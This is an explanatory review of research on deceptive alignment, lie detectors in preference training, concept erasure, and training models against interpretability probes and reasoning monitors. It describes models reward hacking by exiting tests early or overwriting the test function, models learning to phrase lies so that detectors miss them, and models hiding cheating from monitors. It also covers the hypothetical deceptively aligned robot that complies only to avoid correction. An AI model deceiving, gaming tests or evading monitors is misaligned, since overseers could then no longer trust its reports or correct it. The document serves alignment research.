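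A model's internal objective is whatever criterion happened to score well in training, not one that anyone wrote down. In one example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. This is another form of underspecification, in which the training data don't determine what goal the agent uses its abilities to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the internal objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

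In many cases, the wrong objective is probably easier to learn than the intended one. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. These goals are quicker to act on than a calculation about descendants, and they take less information to specify. A model trained in a complicated environment may similarly learn proxies for its intended objective.

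Not every network has an internal objective. A network can serve a purpose by following rules of thumb, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. Watching a model's behaviour cannot establish whether it searches for plans, because that is a fact about its internal workings.

### When concealment pays

Training normally corrects a wrong objective when that objective lowers the reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception, deceptive alignment, in which the model has learned what training rewards and complies only to avoid correction.

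They illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot heads for B on the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B on the remaining three. Waiting gets this robot to B more often whenever more than one run follows training.

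For this to happen, the model must have an objective that extends beyond the current episode, represent what training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end. The example assumes that the robot knows all the relevant facts. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and did not demonstrate the behaviour in a trained model.

### Early proposals to penalise goals

One remedy is to train in more varied situations, so that the wrong objective eventually earns less reward. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough for complicated goals. If the intended objective takes $k$ bits to describe, there can be around $2^k$ simpler ones, and training must include situations that distinguish the intended objective from all of them.

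A 2019 paper also discussed selecting models by their internals. Developers already did this crudely, for instance by penalising large weights. A finer version would examine what a model computes and reject one that pursues a proxy, but the paper judged this out of reach because the tools for inspecting networks were too limited. Even with better tools, the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, and a second system trained to find them could itself have a wrong objective.

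Hubinger's later proposal, relaxed adversarial training, builds on an idea of Paul Christiano's for cases where nobody can produce the input that triggers the misbehaviour. For example, a model might misbehave only when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to find them first.

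The relaxation is that the tester only has to describe the situation. The overseer then uses transparency tools to estimate what the model would do there. If $E$ is the described situation, the penalty is

$$\omega = P(E)\;P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid E)$$

where $P(E)$ is the chance that $E$ arises after release. A situation with a 1% chance of arising, in which the overseer sees a 50% chance of unacceptable behaviour, gives a penalty of 0.005.

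The overseer is a more capable version of the model, with people involved at least at the start. It begins uncertain whether the model will behave harmfully, and lowers its estimate of that likelihood only when it can see enough of the model to rule the behaviour out. An opaque model is therefore penalised even if it is harmless, so training favours models that the overseer can read. Hubinger considered the hardest requirement to be that a readable model exists, performs competitively and is not too hard for training to find.

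The penalty could produce a model that merely looks acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger responds that the overseer needs to work only before the model becomes deceptive, when the danger is ordinary overfitting to the overseer's judgements. During that period, the penalty could enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception. He suggested myopia, meaning that the model has no preferences about anything beyond the current episode and so would gain nothing by waiting for later runs. This plan fails if the model becomes deceptive before the penalty has taken effect.

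Fel and colleagues make a related distinction by using the word "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation", because gradient descent has no intention of hiding anything. A deceptively aligned model would add a different problem, because it could use what it knows about the probe to choose how to act. Experiments on circumvention provide little evidence about that problem.

### Why a goal is harder to penalise than a concept

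For Waterbirds, 64 birds, each shown on two backgrounds, were enough to find a direction worth penalising. No such pairs exist for a hidden goal. A developer would need cases in which the goal is certain to be influencing the model, matched with cases that are identical except that the goal is absent. The developer could create positive examples by planting a goal in a model or instructing a model to play a role, but the resulting direction might represent the instruction or the role instead of a hidden goal.

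A probe could also mislead even when it detects the right content. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can adopt the base objective as its own or represent it only as a fact about its surroundings. Suppose two robots' activations both encode "training rewards corner A", but one robot has adopted that objective while the other is waiting to go to B. Penalising the representation would affect both. During training, both head for A because of the same fact, so even a reliance penalty, which seems more suitable because it targets how the information is used, would not distinguish them. Their decisions would differ only once the threat of correction had gone.

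Researchers have not agreed on what a hidden objective looks like inside a model. The 2019 definition of an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues requires a search process and an explicitly represented objective, yet they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent, unsafe behaviour that concerns them. A model might steer events toward one outcome through many learned rules, none of which is a goal by itself. A penalty on one concept direction would leave most of those rules unchanged.

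Then there is rarity. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in $n$ independent training episodes, and that before training every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ episodes is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million episodes without a failure, the risk of at least one failure in the next million is still about 50%. This estimate assumes that deployment resembles training, which is false for a goal that becomes active only after release. There may also be too few examples to train a probe, because ordinary episodes may contain no activations in which the goal plays a distinctive part.

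Lying is easier to study because researchers can check statements against the facts and collect thousands of examples whose labels are certain. This is probably why the experiments concentrate on it.

### Lie detectors in preference training

People who rate answers may prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effect of giving these raters a lie detector. The detector uses a model's activations to flag suspicious answers, which then go to a more expensive reviewer who can establish the truth.

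Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background information.

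The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the answer.
2. Apply it to the remaining examples and simulate the raters' choices. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so raters chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.
3. Train the model on those choices, either with DPO or by fitting a reward model and running GRPO.
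4. Ask GPT-4o how many of the new model's answers are deceptive. Its verdicts agreed with those of human labellers 91% of the time.

The values in the second step deliberately leave an incentive to lie. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, and the model cannot tell which ones, a lie earns on average

$$-t+2(1-t)=2-3t$$

This is less than the 1 earned for telling the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. A detector that caught half of all lies should therefore have made honesty the better policy for a model that could not adapt its lies.

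With GRPO, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models deceived in more than 85% of answers, and almost all of their lies escaped the detector used in training. The models had learned to phrase lies in ways that it missed. The table compares conditions that led to honesty with conditions that led to evasion.

| What varied | Mostly honest | Mostly deceptive |
|---|---|---|
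| Share of lies the detector catches, with GRPO | 95% caught: 8% of answers deceptive | 57% caught: 93% deceptive |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model, with GRPO and about 70% of lies caught | Strong penalty: deception falls towards zero | Penalty strength below 0.05: about 90% undetected lies |
| Training algorithm | DPO, 82% caught: 15% deceptive | GRPO, below about 70% caught: over 85% deceptive |

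Cundy and Gleave kept the penalty for a detected lie fixed in the main experiment, so the results do not show whether a harsher penalty would have helped.

The difference between the algorithms probably comes from exploration. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, so a lie that the detector happens to miss becomes more common. With DPO, the model never tries out lies of its own. The deception rate under DPO rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the labels favoured lies. Changing the drift penalty did not significantly affect it.

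In all of these runs, the detector read only the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and Cundy and Gleave used it only to label the data. The models being trained could therefore evade it only through their wording, and some did. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) have also trained models with internal scores as rewards, and Fel and colleagues cite that work among studies of circumvention.

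A more capable reward model made evasion easier. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the true value of each answer, about 25% of the GRPO model's answers were deceptive with a detector that caught 88% of lies, and about 90% were deceptive with one that caught 70%. They expect larger models to need fewer examples of missed lies before they can exploit them. But detectors also improve with model size. The probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer rose from 0.981 for a model with one billion weights to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Honesty showed no clear trend with size in training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

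With the detector that caught 57% of lies, most of the model's lies scored just below the threshold for a flag but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have exposed many of them but caused more false alarms. A developer who trains with a detector should therefore look at the whole distribution of scores after training, because a model can trigger few flags and still lie often.

False alarms can do harm in training as well. In one variant, the developer relies on the detector's flags without human review. With 60,000 deceptive and 60,000 truthful answers, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truths would save 48,600 reviews. Results were similar until the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, when deception increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly flagged truths gave the reward model information about the detector. The runs were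 preliminary, but they indicate that raising the detector's sensitivity without human review can increase deception.

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use a lie detector anyway choose one that catches over 90% of lies, train with a low-exploration algorithm such as DPO, strongly penalize drift from a trusted, honest starting model, and keep a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. They used one dataset and tested on the same kind of questions as in training. They also doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models could accept such a strong penalty.

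The tie to an honest starting model is the hardest of these conditions to meet in the case alignment researchers fear, where the starting model already has a hidden goal. Keeping the trained model close to that starting model would then help preserve the goal. The tie helped here because Llama already had honesty training and the starting version seldom lied.

### Making self and other look alike

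In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio (2024) tried training a model to represent itself and others more similarly. If deceiving someone depends on representing them differently from oneself, shrinking that difference might reduce deception. The method needs neither a lie detector nor examples of lies. The idea came from neuroscience. In a brain region involved in empathy, extreme altruists show more overlap between their representations of themselves and others, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

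The training data are pairs of prompts. In one, the model is planning to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob is planning the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the two activations at the output of one attention layer:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}}\big\|_2^2$$

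where $d$ is the length of each activation. Gradient descent adjusts a small set of added weights to lower it, and no other term protects the model's abilities.

In the main test, the model shares a house with Bob, a burglar, and wants to steal an expensive object itself. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues repeated the training five times per model and tested each resulting model on 250 versions of this scenario with new objects and rooms. The last row of the table shows scores on a general test of conversational ability, where higher is better.

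| Measure | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Before training, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| After training, in a treasure hunt | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| After training, in an escape room | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| General ability, before and after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

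Before training, all three models deceived in nearly every treasure hunt and escape room. The method's effect carried over almost completely to these new stories in the two larger models, but it did not reduce Mistral's deception in the treasure hunt. The models could still tell their own perspective from Bob's after training. When asked where Bob would think an object was, the two smaller models stayed at 100% accuracy and the largest dropped to 95.2%.

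It is less clear that greater overlap caused the change. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap, taken across the network, did not change. They found an increase when they measured the attention layers instead. A simpler explanation is that the training taught the models to name the room with the valuable object. That is the natural answer to the "self" prompts, and the loss pushes the activations on the "Bob" prompts towards those on the "self" prompts. Mistral's failure in the treasure hunt fits this explanation, but the larger models' success in both new stories counts against its narrowest form. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model, so the baseline should also be treated with caution.

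In these tests, the model lies to serve a goal that the prompt explicitly assigns. A model that stops misdirecting Bob may have become more honest or worse at pursuing that goal. Either way, these tests don't show how the method would affect a hidden goal that the model acquired in training.

### Finding a planted objective and preventing one

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and studied whether auditors could find it. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could check the auditors' answers, which they couldn't do for a goal that arose by accident. A successful audit shows that a finished model contains readable evidence of its objective. But training against that evidence might have changed the evidence without keeping the objective out.

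A test of prevention would need a different design:

1. Find a training set-up that reliably produces a known wrong objective when nobody intervenes, such as the mazes with red doors.
2. Repeat the training with the internal penalty, and again with a penalty on a random direction.
3. Test all the models where the intended and the wrong objective call for different actions, for instance in mazes with blue doors.
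4. Have auditors search for the wrong objective with tools that played no part in training, without telling them which model is which.

Researchers who plant a goal in a model should also derive the penalty from examples of a different wrong objective. They can collect as many examples of the planted goal as they need, but a developer worried about an unknown goal has none.

Fel and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden file has several of these features, including the random-direction control and a penalty drawn from unrelated tasks. But it targeted reward hacking, which researchers could name in advance and confirm from the log of opened files. A developer would not be able to identify a hidden goal in advance or confirm it from such a log.

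## Testing whether a concept is gone, hidden or still readable

After training a model against a concept, developers need to know whether the model still acts on it and whether a probe can still detect it. Neither answer implies the other, since a résumé screener can represent gender without using it, and a model can keep cheating after the probe for cheating has stopped working. Developers can't answer either question from the final value of the penalty, because training may have lowered it by changing the activations that the probe measures.

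### The order of tests

Fel and colleagues rank detectors in five levels, according to how much of the original probe a tester has to change. With a test of behaviour in front, their ranking gives this procedure:

1. Measure the behaviour with something that does not depend on the penalty, such as accuracy on birds with the wrong background or a log of the files an agent opened.
2. Apply the original probe unchanged.
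3. Fit a new linear probe to the trained model at the same layer, and test it on examples left out of the fitting.
4. Fit a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, at that layer.
5. Fit probes at other layers of the model.
6. Have a separate model look for the concept in the trained model's inputs or outputs.

The first detector that works indicates what training did to the concept.

| First detector that works | What it suggests |
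|---|---|
| Original probe | The concept is still readable where it was before training |
| Refitted linear probe | The concept has moved to a new direction |
| Nonlinear probe | The concept is still at this layer, in a form that linear probes miss |
| Probe at another layer | This layer has lost the concept, but the model represents it elsewhere |
| Separate model | The concept shows in the text, but no probe tested can find it inside the model |
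| None | The concept may be gone, or the probes may be too weak |

Success with a separate model says nothing about what the trained model represents. An outside model can recognise harmful text from its own knowledge.

The results are more informative when combined with the model's behaviour. If the behaviour has improved and the original probe still works, the developer can keep using that probe as a monitor. The most dangerous combination is unchanged behaviour and a failed original probe, because the monitor then misses the continuing misbehaviour. If the behaviour persists and every probe fails, the tester has to keep searching, since the model must be getting the information from somewhere.

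The tester should pass the same texts through the model before and after training. For Countdown, Fel and colleagues used runs written by the original model, so any change in a probe's accuracy came from the activations, not the text. But a trained model might cheat in ways that those runs do not contain. Testing a model that had the same training without the penalty also helps, because ordinary training changes activations too.

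Most of the scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

### A concept can move, disappear or change form

Fel and colleagues found three forms of circumvention in their Waterbirds experiments. In the simplest, the encoder moves the concept away from a fixed penalised direction, and a refitted linear probe is enough to detect it.

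The encoder can also lose information about the concept. With the gradient-times-input penalty on the last layer of DINOv2, the average activations for land and water backgrounds converged until they nearly coincided. The original direction's performance fell almost to chance, and newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 better than the linear one, which suggests that training destroyed information about the background instead of hiding it. But 0.84 is far above chance, so any erasure was only partial. In ResNet-50, another image network, a linear probe could still read the background throughout training with the same penalty.

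Developers can influence which of these happens. When Fel and colleagues weakened the gradient that reaches the encoder through the factor $\langle z,v\rangle$ in gradient-times-input, the original probe kept working. When they strengthened it past a critical point, the probe abruptly failed, and a larger $\lambda$ lowered this point. At the last layer, the original probe still scored near 1.0 under penalties without that factor, such as the plain gradient, but it failed under the penalties with the highest worst-group accuracy. At block 9, it scored between 0.98 and 1.0 under every penalty, but worst-group accuracy was lower there.

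In the third form, the concept stays in the activations but no linear probe can find it. Fel and colleagues saw this after linear erasure, which is meant to remove a concept from the activations rather than penalise its use.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept from them better than by giving every example the same answer. If $z'$ is the edited activation and $c$ the concept, the requirement is

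$$\mathrm{Cov}(z',c)=0$$

For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that both groups have the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues' method, from *LEACE* (2023), meets the requirement with the smallest possible change to the activations. Apart from a constant, it computes

$$z'=z-\langle g,z\rangle\,v$$

where $v$ is the difference of means and $g$ is the direction of the best linear probe, scaled so that $\langle g,v\rangle=1$. In the résumé example with two-number activations, $v=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,-1)$. The probe detects an amount $z_1-z_2$ of gender, and subtracting it along $v$ turns $(z_1,z_2)$ into $(z_2,z_2)$. The gender signal has gone, and the length of the résumé is still there.

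Other methods reach a similar end by different routes:

- Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, fits a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes it as one of several methods that guard only against linear classifiers.
- R-LACE sets a linear predictor that tries to recover the concept against a projection that tries to prevent this, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains.
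- SPLINCE adds the condition that the edit must preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2 while the whole network was training. The original direction then scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. LEACE had given land and water backgrounds the same average activation, but their activations still spread around that average in different directions, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Within two layers, the network had made the background readable to linear probes again. A developer who tested only with linear probes at block 9 would have concluded that the background was gone.

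LEACE may have met its guarantee despite the score of 0.59. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks pairs of examples, even when the averages are equal. A linear probe can also do slightly better than chance on new examples, because the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser.

Probe results also depend on whether the activations are taken before or after the eraser. In another set of runs, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer and probed the activations just before it. Refitted linear and nonlinear probes both stayed above 0.96. The encoder didn't have to delete the background, because the eraser removed it before the readout. A linear probe applied after the eraser would have been near chance by design.

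Some erasers also protect against nonlinear probes, but they remove more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brought probe accuracy close to chance in some configurations, and the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the original representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measured how much less useful a representation becomes for the task as this protection increases. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better.

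### Why a fixed projection fails

A projection that deletes one direction during training seems safer than a penalty, because nothing along that direction can reach the later layers. Fel and colleagues used a small linear model to show why the concept comes back anyway. The model computes an activation $z=Wx$ from the input features $x$. A projection $P$ then deletes a direction $a$ of length one, and a readout $w$ makes the prediction:

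$$h=Pz,\qquad P=I-aa^\top,\qquad \hat y=\langle w,h\rangle$$

Before the projection, the model represented an unwanted feature $x_u$ only along $a$, so the projection removes it completely. Training then continues with $P$ fixed. If $\delta=\hat y-y$ is the error on an example and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step on the squared error $\tfrac12\delta^2$ changes the encoder by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb E[\delta\,x]^\top$$

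Every part of this update points along $Pw$, what remains of the readout after the projection. None of it points along $a$, because $a^\top P=0$, so the old representation of $x_u$ receives no gradient and does not change.

Meanwhile the task error creates a new one. Let $\beta$ be the weight that $x_u$ has in the best linear prediction of the label, which measures its value to the task. Just after the projection, every prediction lacks the term $\beta x_u$. If $x_u$ has variance 1 and is independent of the other features, and the model already uses those features correctly, then $\mathbb E[\delta x_u]=-\beta$. The encoder starts to represent $x_u$ along $Pw$, and the prediction's weight on it grows in one step from zero to

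$$\Delta\hat\beta=\eta\,\|Pw\|^2\,\beta$$

With a readout of strength $\|Pw\|=1$, a task value of $\beta=0.3$ and a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, this is $0.1\times1\times0.3=0.03$, so one step restores a tenth of the lost weight. If the readout stays fixed, each further step restores a tenth of what is still missing, and more than half of the original weight is back after seven steps.

The rate depends on $\beta$, so a feature with no value to the task would not return. In a network with many layers, every layer before the projection receives the same signal to rebuild the feature, so it can reappear in more places.

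The rebuilt feature also shares a direction with features that the model should use, because the readout already reads them along $Pw$. Deleting that direction can therefore damage the wanted features. When Fel and colleagues erased the rebuilt feature in a small residual network, accuracy fell to about 50%, although 65.2% was achievable without that feature. The Waterbirds runs with LEACE at the last layer showed a milder overlap. In DINOv2, the cosine similarity between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 (1 would mean identical directions). In the sycophancy experiment, the corresponding similarity stayed below 0.1.

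### Refitting too often

Because the concept moves, Fel and colleagues tried repeatedly measuring it and refitting the projection to match. They did this in the small residual network, which had one nonlinear block before the projection and one after. The result depended on how often they refitted the projection.

| Measurement | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---:|---:|
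| Variation in the concept that a linear probe explains ($R^2$) | 0.90–0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after erasing the concept again | About 50% | 80% |

The best possible accuracy on the task was 80.6%, so with frequent refits the model still used the concept almost fully. A linear probe found almost no trace of the concept, but a nonlinear probe still explained 99% of the variation. Fel and colleagues connect this outcome to one of the main concerns about training against interpretability tools, although here the concept was hidden only from linear probes.

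These figures come from one seed. In a similar experiment with five seeds and a refit every 20 steps, the concept started out linear and changed to the nonlinear form after about 600 steps. The interval in the table is therefore not a safe threshold, because a longer run can produce the same outcome with less frequent refits.

A nonlinear probe can succeed even when the model does not use the concept. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block after the projection, a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the variation, but the model's accuracy fell to chance because its linear readout could not use the feature in that form. A nonlinear probe could also recover the feature from an untrained network. To test whether the model uses a concept, the developer can erase the concept again and compare the model's accuracy with the best possible without it. If the model's accuracy is well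 above that level, the model is still using the concept.

### Readings from the language models

The language-model experiments mostly produced the first form of circumvention, in which the concept moved but a linear probe could still read it. The Countdown figures are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions), and the other figures are AUROCs.

| Experiment | Original probe, before → after | Refitted linear probe | Training runs |
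|---|---:|---:|---|
| Countdown, attached scores | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 | Average of three seeds |
| Countdown, other methods | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 | Average of three seeds |
| Harmlessness, attached scores | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | One seed |
| Harmlessness, detached scores | 0.87 → 0.84–0.86 | Not needed | One seed |
| Sycophancy, gradient-times-input penalty | 0.981 → 0.931 | 1.00 | One run |

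Attached scoring damaged the original probe the most. In the Countdown readings without it, the probe's error rate still rose, from 2% to at least 10%. A company that kept using its old probe after attached training would have had a monitor little better than chance, even though a new probe on the same activations was nearly perfect.

In the harmlessness runs, the original probe failed within 50 updates whether the developers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. To isolate the cause, Fel and colleagues started with a training loss that used a frozen copy to score only the model's output. Adding an attached probe penalty to that loss lowered the original probe's score from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between different methods, although it too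 rests on one seed.

A nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear one, about the same gap as in a model trained without a harm penalty. The nonlinear form seen in the small network therefore did not appear here, even with a refit after every update.

The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient passed back through the earlier layers. Checking for the concept at another layer therefore requires training a new probe there.

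The amount a concept direction has rotated also doesn't reliably show whether a probe still works. The harmfulness direction in Mistral rotated by about 50° under the frozen copy's reward, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. A probe's direction differs from the difference of means, so the difference of means can rotate a long way while the probe still separates the examples.

The refitted probe's perfect detection of sycophancy may partly reflect how easy the test sentences are to tell apart. The test contained 96 pairs of replies built from ten fixed sentences, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the model stood by its answer. The probe used activations from before the answer letter but after much of that wording.

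Independent studies also find that refitted probes can usually recover the concept. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues conclude that their method preserves monitorability because a linear probe can decode the concept after training. Fel and colleagues' results support this for refitted probes but contradict it for the original probe, so a claim that a concept "remains monitorable" should specify the detector. Wehner and Fritz trained against toxicity probes and found that refitting restored high accuracy, while using a varied set of probes gave little extra protection. They were surprised that preference training preserved detection better with rankings from probes than with rankings from a text classifier.

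Researchers knew of the basic problem before large language models. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg studied training networks to produce representations that defeat a classifier for attributes of a text's author. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, their work shows that defeating this classifier does not guarantee removal, because another classifier trained afterwards may still recover the attribute. The newer experiments also describe where the concept goes and which detector can find it. Other researchers have trained models specifically to defeat detectors, and some of those models succeeded.

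### A checklist for testing a trained model

- *Held-out detectors.* Keep at least one detector out of training and out of every choice of settings or saved version. If developers pick the version that scores best on a detector, they have trained against it indirectly. Fit and test new probes on separate examples, and vary the wording so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising a template.
- *Refitting schedule.* Record how often training updated the penalised direction, and take measurements just before an update, when the concept has had the most time to move. If the schedule is frequent and linear probes find nothing, fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer and a linear one a few layers later.
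- *Run length.* Repeat the tests on saved versions up to the last step of the planned run. After 400 updates with attached scores, the original harmfulness probe in Mistral scored 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. With the frozen copy's reward, it still scored 0.85 after 400 updates, but the answers had become useless by then, so the behaviour needs testing at every stage as well. Stopping early can help if permitted features predict the unwanted one. In the linear model with a correlation of 0.9 between them, training quickly recovered all but about 5% of the lost performance while the model regained only half of its reliance. The rest of the reliance returned later.
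- *Activation norms.* Compare the lengths of the activations with those in the original model. Fel and colleagues excluded tokens from the harm penalty when their activations were more than twice the original median length, and attached training eventually pushed tokens past that limit. Those tokens no longer added to the penalty, so it could fall while the answers stayed harmful. Report the share of excluded tokens, and include them when testing the probes.

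## Whether to train on a detector or keep it for testing

A held-out detector is informative because training has never rewarded the model for evading it. Training on the detector gives the developer a chance to change the model, but makes the detector less informative. AI safety researchers disagree about when, if ever, this is worth doing.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not estimate the proportions, and much of the later dispute is about them.

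Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is that developers who use an interpretability technique to examine how a model produces an output should train only on the output, never on the method or on what the technique reveals about it. Breaking the rule teaches the model to defeat the technique, so developers lose the ability to see misbehaviour when they most need it.

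A made-up example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a safe model, 36% produce an unsafe model that the detector catches, and 4% produce an unsafe model that it misses. A developer who uses the detector only for testing discards every model that fails and trains another. Of the models that pass, 4 in 64 are unsafe, or 6.25%. A developer who trains on the detector instead never sees a failure, because training changes all the catchable models until they pass. If a share $h$ of those models hide the problem instead of losing it, the chance of ending up with an unsafe model is

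$$0.04+0.36\,h$$

This is 4% if $h=0$ and 22% if $h=0.5$. Training on the detector is the better choice only if $h$ is below 6.25%, which means training must really fix about 94% of the models it changes. The developer also learns from testing that more than a third of runs go wrong, which is a reason to look for the cause. But the example assumes that the developer can afford to start again after each failure, which might cost too much for a very large model.

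### Evidence from written reasoning

Critics most often cite a result from a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz describes in detail. The researchers trained an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The agent could pass the tests for its coding tasks without solving them, for example by making the program exit early or by raising an error that caused the tests to be skipped. A language model that read the agent's reasoning detected this cheating far more accurately than one that saw only its actions.

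Baker and colleagues then reduced the agent's reward when the monitor flagged cheating. Early in training this worked, and the agent was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. In a simpler task with a planted loophole, where the researchers could verify every case of cheating, the penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one but still cheated often, and the monitor no longer detected it. Without that independent check, the researchers would have seen the flags disappear and might have concluded that the penalty had worked. They recommended against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

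The study's warning about incentives also applies to activations. Cheating still earned a reward, and a penalty that acted only through the reward was enough to teach evasion. The study is less useful for estimating how much of their ability to detect cheating developers would lose by training against a probe. An agent can carry out a plan that it leaves out of its written reasoning, but a plan that affects its actions has to be represented somewhere in its activations. Developers can fit a new probe to look for it there, while a new text monitor would have no written plan to find. However, attached scoring lets gradient descent compute exactly how to move the activations away from a probe, which a penalty on text cannot do.

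Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with activations. They trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They used a probe fitted to other kinds of data to detect cheating, and reduced the model's reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. No gradient passed through the probe, but most of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The models first found ways to cheat that the probe had misjudged from the start. Their activations also shifted away from what the probe detected, but only after cheating had become common.

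A probe fitted to earlier cheating runs in the same environment suppressed the behaviour much better than the first probe. But when the researchers used it in runs with new random seeds, the activations moved away from it about as far as they had from the first. A developer can therefore change the behaviour and still damage the detector. Detaching the score still seems to reduce this risk, as Fel and colleagues found, but does not eliminate it.

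### Replies to the objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote that study, argued earlier in 2026 that the field should investigate training on internals before ruling it out. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and developers accept this when the proxy measures behaviour. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Some requirements may also be easiest to specify in terms of internals, such as that a model should not behave well merely because it knows someone is watching.

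Nanda's critics answer that training on a model's internals is different because it leaves developers nothing else to check. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check the activations. Nanda replies that interpretability tools may fail separately, so training against a linear probe might leave others working. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, since he does not trust any existing lie detector.

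Another reply is that a detector can become inaccurate even if developers never train on it, because ordinary training also changes activations. Detectors can also influence training indirectly. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this, but acknowledged that developers who fix only the loopholes a monitor finds may push a model towards the ones it misses. If users can see a model's reasoning, their ratings also put pressure on that reasoning. In a comment on the study, Evan Hubinger added that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even without such pressure.

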